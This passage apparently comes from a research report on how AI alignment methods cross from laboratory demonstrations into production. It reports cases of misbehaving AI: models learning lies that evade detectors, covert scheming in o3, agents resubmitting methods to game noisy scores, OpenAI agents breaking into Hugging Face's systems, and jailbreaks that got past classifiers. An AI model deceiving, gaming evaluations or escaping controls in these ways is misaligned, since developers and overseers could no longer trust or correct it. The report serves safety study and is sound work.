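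Wentworth's standard also differs from production use. RLHF went from research into commercial models, so by the usual measure it crossed the valley of death. Wentworth would ask whether it brings anyone closer to aligning an AI system far more capable than people, and widespread use in today's products can't show whether it does.

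## Case histories of alignment methods that were scaled or left small

An alignment method can stay small for good reasons, so its absence from commercial models does not prove that nobody was responsible for the middle stage. A case is an ownership failure only if it meets three conditions. First, the method showed promise, preferably by beating a reasonable alternative. Second, its neglect has no technical explanation, such as a failed test, an unsolved obstacle or a simpler method that does the same job. Third, nobody took on the next stage, although at least one organisation could have afforded it. If a willing team lacked only the money, the case fits the funding explanation instead.

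The third condition is the hardest to check, because labs rarely announce that they tried a method for a week and dropped it. A lack of publications therefore can't establish an ownership failure, though a single published failure or large test can rule one out.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of an alignment method that crossed the valley. Its inventors wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. People compare pairs of attempts at a task, and a second model, called the reward model, is trained on their choices to predict which attempt they will prefer. The developer then trains the main system to produce attempts that the reward model scores highly.

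Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, starting with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 2019, followed by larger models that summarised text in 2020 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2022. In the GPT-3 study, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

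OpenAI took the method from toy demonstration to mass product in about five years, without handing it to anyone else. The company also had a commercial reason to pay for each larger test, because better answers made the product more valuable.

Developers still use RLHF widely, but its role is shrinking. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. It also describes how models learn to exploit the human ratings used in RLHF, for instance by writing persuasive falsehoods or agreeing with users who are wrong.

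### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights w from labelled examples. For a prompt of n tokens (words or parts of words) with activations x₁ to xₙ, its score is

(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

and it flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Probes cost very little to run because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, as a research tool.

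Google DeepMind did the work between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype for probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyber attacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. The standard linear probe missed 14% of these requests in short prompts and 99% in very long prompts made up mostly of ordinary code.

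The collapse comes from averaging scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack request takes up 50 tokens that each score +10, while every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues so designed a probe that averages over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Though trained only on short prompts, it missed 9% of attacks in short prompts and 3% in long ones. An older design also handled long prompts when trained on them, but that training cost 22 times as much.

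They compared the new probe with language models asked to classify the same prompts. On a combined measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe had an error of 2.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.2%. The error bars are wide, so the three performed about equally well, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to Flash appeared to work better than either method alone. The probe did much worse when another AI system rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, missing 42% of them, compared with 21% for Flash.

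According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. The word "informed" does not specify which design the company installed, but an academic technique did reach production.

There was no formal handoff. One part of the new design, which lets the probe learn which tokens to weight most, came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so they probably brought part of the method with them.

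The deployed probes check what users ask for. Researchers would also like to use probes to detect when the model itself is lying, which is harder. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested four kinds of lie detector on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on 13 models trained to lie about their beliefs. Developers therefore have a technical reason not to use probes as a safeguard against a deceptive model.

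### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate language models that do a similar job to Google's probes. Anthropic writes a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them to screen users' requests and the commercial model's answers. The method guards mainly against users with bad intentions, so it is an alignment method only in a loose sense.

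Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak defense Anthropic published in early 2025, had little small-scale testing because Anthropic tried it on a commercial model almost from the start. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. Compared with the model without classifiers, a revised version cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests, and needed about 24% more computation.

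Anthropic's own rules created the demand for the classifiers, which did not make its model more useful to customers. Kramár and colleagues cite the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, which a model meets if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed those safeguards, and it released the model with the classifiers.

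Gleave's team found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 that got past the production classifiers. The computing power the classifiers needed also remained a concern after release. In early 2026 Anthropic described a new version that uses probes as part of its screening and needs about a fortieth of the computing power of a comparable design without probes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were for a time the most prominent tool in interpretability, and they show how a method can fail to reach production even with several rich sponsors. Each number in a model's activations usually takes part in representing many concepts at once, which makes the activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of "features" from a large learned dictionary, using only a few features at a time. Its training minimises

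(reconstruction error) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where a higher λ forces it to use fewer features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

Anthropic showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in a tiny one-layer language model. Many people doubted that the method would work on a large model, and scaling it was a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then selling. They found features for deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature.

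Larger dictionaries gave diminishing returns. Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 4 million features and another with about 34 million. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 35% of the smaller dictionary's features and 65% of the larger one's never became active. The larger dictionary therefore had about eight times as many features but only about four times as many working ones, roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and reports fewer dead features. But OpenAI said that complete coverage would need billions or trillions of features and would be hard to achieve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*.

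Templeton and colleagues worked on a model in production, but nobody depended on their results to run it. They also lacked a rigorous way to tell whether the features matched what the model was computing.

Sparse autoencoders then did badly against simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for tasks where probes built on sparse autoencoders would outperform ordinary probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They add that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better.

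At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals, they ought to be able to do something new already. They tested this by using them to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

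Smith and colleagues said they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this result, similar findings elsewhere and known flaws in the method. The method had helped them find a misleading pattern in their own data, where harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, and they did not call it useless. But they suspected the field had invested too much in it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector cope with new jailbreaks, he argued, so the failure didn't show that the list was bad. He thought interpretability would matter most where developers lack the labelled examples of worrying behaviour that a linear probe needs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful requests was only one of several disappointments,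 and that successes would be easier to find if the method were good.

Marks's objection has some force, since AISI's models that had learned to lie are close to the situation he describes. But while it justifies studying the method further, it does not yet justify a developer putting it into a product. Later evidence is also discouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

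By late 2026 sparse autoencoders were a common research tool with no well-known role in production. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that their usefulness depended on the task and the alternatives they were compared with. In one test of controlling a model's output language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, though the two used different settings. In another study, a sparse autoencoder improved a multilingual search system by removing information about language. *AuditBench* (2026) includes sparse autoencoders among the tools for an AI agent that searches other models for hidden behaviours.

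Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described his team's move away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards work that researchers can test on today's systems. The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only when those fail.

The selection account best explains the retreat from sparse autoencoders. The case doesn't meet the test for an ownership failure, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all paid for large tests. Training was expensive, but cost doesn't explain the retreat, because DeepMind cut back after it had already trained a large set of autoencoders.

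### Lie detectors in training

A developer could also use a lie detector earlier, while people are rating a model's answers. The developer first trains a probe on answers already known to be honest or deceptive. New answers that the probe flags as suspicious go to an expensive, careful rater, and the rest go to a cheap one. The ratings train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, and the probe is not used again.

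A lie that gets past the probe may earn a good rating, so the model could learn to tell lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this at FAR AI on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 artificial conversations in which the model has a reason to hide something. Accurate detectors produced mostly honest models. With poor detectors, more than 80% of the answers became deceptive, Cundy said in a December 2025 talk, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*.

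Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR AI, then repeated the experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. They set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in its test data. After training, the smallest model gave undetected deceptive answers 34% of the time, and the largest still did so 14% of the time. The trend was favourable, but the result for the largest model comes from a single run.

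The experiment also shows that outsiders can do more of the middle stage than the usual figures for computing power suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues stored the original model at four bits per parameter and trained only small additions to it. At that precision, 405 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, and a single machine with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Some university departments share machines with as much memory. Those departments may find it harder to supply the engineers, because FAR AI's team had to write its own training software and reduce memory use at every step. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for most of the project.

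False alarms are the main technical obstacle. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on conversations like the ones it later checked wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of honest answers in all but the smallest Llama model. When trained on a different set, it flagged more than 30% of the honest answers from Qwen, another family of models. If a developer collected 100,000 answers and 5,000 were lies, a detector with a 30% false alarm rate would catch 4,500 lies and flag 28,500 honest answers, so the careful raters would have to check about a third of the answers.

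Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which gives every flagged answer a bad rating without asking anyone to check it. It reduced deception about as well, even when the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the honest answers. They did not measure whether the treatment made the models worse at other things, which a company would need to know before using it.

The experiment was still artificial. A formula replaced the human raters, and every comparison paired an honest answer with a deceptive one, which is rare in real data. The researchers tested no models that reason at length before answering, although such models are now central to what the labs sell. The experiment covers part of the middle stage, and the rest would need someone with a commercial training system.

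No lab has publicly taken that step, but the study appeared only in the summer of 2026, so the lack of public adoption is weak evidence. RLHF's role is also shrinking, which could leave the method with less to improve by the time a lab tries it. If no lab has tried it by 2028, and nobody has published a failure or a better alternative, the case for an ownership failure will be much stronger.

### Debate between models

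Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that when two systems argue for different answers, lies would be easier to expose than to defend, so a human judge could reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

The first demonstration in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% when the pixels were random to 89% when the debaters chose them.

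In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with large language models. The debaters had read a story, and the judges had to answer questions about it without reading it. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

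Debate has also run into a theoretical obstacle. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments so long and tangled that even an honest debater who knows the conclusion is wrong can't find the faulty step. The judge then can't tell who is right. Researchers have since proposed rule changes to address this, but even after a proof that a set of rules would work, much work would remain before developers could use them to train a commercial model.

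Debate had continued support from researchers, including Irving, who worked on it at DeepMind and then at AISI. It may have lacked an urgent use, because for most of this period people could still judge chatbots' answers directly, and RLHF could use those judgments with fewer resources than debate required. Mixed results and low demand explain why debate stayed small at least as well as the lack of an owner does. Demand could rise as models take on work that few people can check.

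### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed assistance games in 2016. In these games, a person and an assistant share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to work it out from what the person does, and has reason to ask when it is unsure. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that someone wants coffee and a 40% chance that they want tea. If serving the wrong drink loses 10 points and asking loses 1, guessing coffee loses 4 points on average, so the assistant should ask. RLHF has no such built-in reason to ask, because it uses the reward model's score in place of the goal.

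The first experiments used a small simulated navigation task. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, also at Berkeley, built an assistant that helps people construct houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish a building. This task was much harder than the navigation task, but it was still artificial.

Laidlaw and colleagues gave two reasons why earlier work had stayed small. The assistant has to plan without knowing which of an enormous number of possible goals a person has, which quickly becomes too much to compute. It also needs an accurate model of how people behave, because it will misread the goal of anyone who makes mistakes it doesn't expect. Their assistant eased both problems in Minecraft but did not solve them for conversation.

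Of the four methods that have not reached production, this one comes closest to an ownership failure. It showed promise, and no published test has found that it fails on language models. Its inventors had no commercial model to try it on, and no frontier lab has a well-known project to try it. But the computational obstacle is real and labs already had a cheaper method in RLHF, so a lab's managers could reasonably have declined to pursue it even if they knew all this.

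### What the crossings had in common

| Method | First demonstration | Largest well-known test | Position in late 2026 | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Atari games and simulated robots, 2017 (OpenAI and DeepMind) | Commercial chatbots (OpenAI, then other labs) | In production, with a shrinking role | Improved the product |
| Probes | Research on neural networks, 2016 (academics) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google DeepMind) | In production against misuse; unreliable against trained deception | Very cheap screening |
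| Constitutional classifiers | Commercial Claude models, 2025 (Anthropic) | The same models, with real users (Anthropic) | In production | Required by company policy |
| Sparse autoencoders | One-layer language model, 2023 (Anthropic) | Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Research tool | Simpler methods often did better |
| Lie detectors in training | Llama models up to 8 billion parameters, 2025 (FAR AI) | Llama with 405 billion parameters (FAR AI) | Research | Too new; false alarms |
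| Debate | Handwritten digits, 2018 (OpenAI) | Large language models answering questions (Google DeepMind and others) | Research | Mixed results; little demand so far |
| Assistance games | Simulated navigation, 2016 (Berkeley) | Minecraft building (Berkeley) | Research | Hard to compute; no lab took it up |

Working at a lab helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a method into production. Of the seven methods, lab researchers first demonstrated four, two of which reached production, and outsiders first demonstrated three, one of which did. With so few cases, a different outcome for a single method could reverse the comparison.

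The cases divide more clearly by whether a lab already needed the method. Each method that was scaled solved a problem that a lab had with a model it was selling. RLHF made answers better, and both kinds of screening let a company release a capable model while limiting misuse. The other four methods address dangers that matter most in future systems, or offer understanding that no product team had asked for. GAO found a similar pattern at the Pentagon, where projects did better when the future user had helped to choose them.

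This pattern could partly be hindsight, because it is easy to say that a product needed a method once the product uses it. In 2017, few people would have said that a company with no chatbot needed a method for training simulated robots to do backflips. A fairer test would be to ask labs' product teams today which safety problems they would pay to solve, then check in five years which methods have reached products.

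Outsiders did little of the middle stage for the methods that reached production. In all three cases, the lab that installed the method had also run the realistic tests, so its staff didn't need to trust anyone else's figures. FAR AI's work on lie detectors shows that outsiders can do a good part of the middle stage with open-weight models, but it doesn't yet show that a lab will adopt the result.

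None of the seven is a clear ownership failure, but that is less reassuring than it looks because all seven are well known, and methods become well known partly because somebody took them further. The best example of an ownership failure would be a promising 2020 paper that nobody followed up, and it would be missing from almost any list of famous methods. Secrecy also biases the evidence. A lab might be using debate in training, or might have tried assistance games and found that they don't work, without saying so.

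Tracing an ordinary sample would avoid the first problem. Silva counted 34 safety papers for 2020, few enough for a small team to follow up every one that proposed a method. The team could search for later tests on larger models, then ask the researchers and the labs why the work had stopped. Some labs would refuse to answer, but the researchers' replies alone would show how often work on a promising method stopped even though it had failed no test, no better method existed and no one had looked at it.

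## Attempts to bridge the gap in alignment research

Governments, charities and frontier labs now run many schemes to help outsiders develop alignment methods or test them on larger models. Most supply one thing, such as computing power, money or a placement with a lab researcher, and report how much of it they gave out. Those totals do not show whether any developer has adopted a method in production.

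### Computing power and access

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets academics study the internals of open-weight models that are too big for their own machines. The NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for it in 2024. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change, and NDIF's servers run it on a copy of the model that many users share. An early pilot offered the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Users can share a copy because they don't change its parameters, so NDIF suits probes much better than methods that retrain a model.

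The US national AI research resource is more flexible because it also gives researchers time on general-purpose machines. Its pilot opened in January 2024 with safe and trustworthy AI among its first priorities, but alignment researchers share the machines with people working on medicine, the environment and many other subjects.

Both schemes give researchers access they lacked, but neither makes anyone responsible for getting a successful method into use. Counts of users or papers don't measure adoption. To track it, the managers could list every alignment method that passed a test on their machines, then ask the labs two years later which ones they had tried.

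The labs' own programmes mostly pay for requests to commercial models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety researchers. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, enough to test a model in 50,000 short conversations. But requests alone give no access to a model's activations or training, so credits are more useful for showing that a problem exists than for testing a solution.

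Outside testers also face legal risks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe non-disclosure agreements that keep researchers from publishing the jailbreaks they find. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and labs' protections for people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. These obstacles also affect people who build safeguards, because they have to attack a safeguard to show that it works.

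### Grants

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services provides computing time. OpenAI later committed $7.5 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects.

Charities have made larger offers. Early in 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million within five months. Several funders committed more than $30 million to FAR AI alone that year.

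These programmes ease a shortage of money, but mostly for work below frontier scale. A middle-stage test at a frontier lab could cost about $3 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's largest grant. The same grant would pay for much more work on open-weight models.

AISI could measure the effect of its grants by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off, as Howell did for energy firms. Three years after the decision, it could ask both groups whether any developer had tested their method on a commercial model, and whether any had put it into production. With 60 projects in a round, AISI could detect only a very large difference, so it would need to combine several rounds.

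A lab that funds outside research may not use the results. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, partly with money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The obvious users of the results were OpenAI's own superalignment team, which worked on the same problem. OpenAI broke up that team in May 2024, when most of the funded research could barely have started. The researchers kept their grants, but many of the people best placed to use their results had left or changed jobs.

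### Fellowships

Fellowships let an outsider work with someone who might use the result, which helps with both access and the handoff. MATS, the largest such programme in AI safety, has paired several hundred people with mentors at labs, non-profits and universities, usually for about three months. For 2026 the Anthropic Fellows Program advertised four months of work with Anthropic mentors, $3,850 a week in pay and about $15,000 a month for computing.

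MATS says that about 80% of its earlier participants still work on AI safety, and Anthropic says that about 40% of its first fellows joined the company. These figures matter because researchers take methods with them when they move, as Engels probably did with probes. But the figures don't measure whether anyone continued the projects. The programmes should also count how many projects the host lab continued after the fellow left, and how many of those reached a commercial model.

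### Joint tests with outside groups

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on a method for reducing "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI trained versions of two commercial models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles that forbade covert actions, such as hiding a mistake or deliberately failing a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

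The study was a real middle-stage test because it combined OpenAI's models and training system with an outside group's expertise. OpenAI provided access to the models and might also take over the method afterwards. The weakness was that the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested. When the researchers made them less aware of this, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. OpenAI already used the underlying training technique in its products, which should have made adoption easier, but the study did not report whether any released model had received the new training.

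Outsiders can also check evidence that a lab gathered itself. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake. Automated graders had seen some models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a model is rewarded for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to hide its intentions there. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and offered to review similar documents for other companies. Such reviews take far fewer resources than repeating an experiment, but the reviewer depends on what the lab chooses to share.

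### Automated alignment researchers

Another way to get through more middle-stage work is to have AI systems do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten common failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow.

Five copies of an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before trying again.

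For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

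The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the small model. It also shows the larger model on which the researchers later repeated the training.

| Failure | Small model | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 96% | Qwen, 4 billion (2 times) |
| Deception | Gemma, 2 billion | 82% | Gemma, 9 billion (4.5 times) |
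| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen, 2 billion | 79% | Qwen, 4 billion (2 times) |
| Jailbreaks | Phi, 3.8 billion | 67% | Olmo, 7 billion (1.8 times) |
| Social bias | Olmo, 7 billion | 60% | Phi, 14 billion (2 times) |
| Privacy violation | Phi, 3.8 billion | 57% | Phi, 14 billion (3.7 times) |
| Power seeking | Llama, 3 billion | 41% | Phi, 14 billion (4.7 times) |
| Hallucination | Llama, 3 billion | 40% | Llama, 8 billion (2.7 times) |
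| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo, 7 billion | 39% | Phi, 14 billion (2 times) |
| Sycophancy | Qwen, 2 billion | 26% | Qwen, 4 billion (2 times) |

The gains also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten failures and both model sizes. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach that Wei and colleagues had published in 2023. The agents could therefore help with the backlog of toy demonstrations by trying other people's methods on new models. They are also cheap, at about $4 an hour each. A full run with five agents costs at most $960, excluding GPUs.

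### From a larger small model to a commercial one

The deception result is useful evidence about the start of the middle stage. A method that worked only because of some quirk of a 2-billion-parameter model would probably have failed on one 4.5 times as large. But 9 billion parameters is small. Three more 4.5-fold increases would be needed to reach about 820 billion, roughly the scale of the largest open-weight models. The two Gemma models also share much of their design. The test of power seeking was harder in this respect because it moved from Llama to Phi.

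Two further experiments used models closer to commercial scale. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model, and each group reduced all ten failures at once. Because the agents searched for methods directly on the larger models, these results show that the search works at that size but don't show whether a method found on a small model carries over.

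The other experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, could create training data for it but not change the training method. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

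That comparison probably makes Sonnet's solution look better than it is. The search picked the best of its attempts using the same kind of audit that gave the final score, while Anthropic's training for the released model had to deal with much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model goes through. If they did not, the method would be of little use in production.

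The work still shows how much access matters. Outsiders could repeat the small experiments, because the code is public, but not the one on an unfinished commercial model, which Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could also use the method, but the study does not report that any released model includes it. The company could measure adoption by counting how many of the ten winning methods its training teams tried, how many they kept, and how many still worked in the finished model.

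### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each participant had up to eight hours and earned $150 an hour. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea that passed the capability check closed about 10% of the gap.

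Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents revised their ideas many times after seeing results and the people could not. For three failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check for damage to its other abilities. A researcher who saw that a method had made the model worse at mathematics would normally adjust it and try again.

Chance also helped the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The researchers confirmed 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 were of this kind.

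In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs with a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that generating ideas was not the main constraint on these ten problems. But all ten have benchmarks that can score an attempt within minutes. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days would be much slower to study, and no benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

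### A minimum standard for safeguards

Grants and automated researchers increase the supply of methods. A rule or public commitment can increase demand for them by requiring a developer to show a working method before it goes ahead. Someone at the company then becomes responsible for finding one, as happened with constitutional classifiers under Anthropic's own policy.

FAR AI tried to create such demand in July 2026 with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that some developers' models already withstand in production, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the necessary methods don't exist.

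FAR AI also tested four models by automatically combining known jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which FAR AI defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find universal jailbreaks in every subject tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for less than $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A more skilled attacker could do better, so these figures are useful for comparing models but don't measure their absolute safety.

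The gap between the four models fits the handoff account better than the funding account, because Google and xAI, which make the two weaker models, can afford safeguards that their competitors already use. The gap doesn't fit the selection account well either, because the methods work. However, this evidence concerns the spread of proven methods between developers, which comes after the valley of death. A defence that no company has deployed can't help raise a standard built by spreading proven methods.

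The standard is voluntary, though FAR AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Its effect should be easy to measure, because FAR AI can run the same tests on each company's next model. FAR AI also kept some attacks secret, so if new models resist only the published ones, their developers have probably prepared for the test without improving their safeguards in general.

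### Safety cases before training

Commitments to test models for severe risks are already common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published such policies. Laws create some demand too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match new requirements in California and the European Union. But the framework applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, so it creates little demand for methods that make training itself safer.

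OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

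OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training are unusually clear about who is responsible. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A researcher with a promising method would therefore know who it might help.

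Some of the guidelines also call for specific methods. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set threshold. A lab that adopts this rule needs a reliable way to detect such awareness, which interpretability researchers could help provide.

A requirement to show that training is safe doesn't always create demand for better alignment, though. Suppose a run has a 2% chance of a serious escape, and the company must get this below 0.1% to go ahead. A monitor that stops 96% of escapes would reduce the chance to 0.08%. A new alignment method that halved the number of attempts would only reduce it to 1% on its own, and the company wouldn't need it once it had the monitor. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies heavily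 on security and sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

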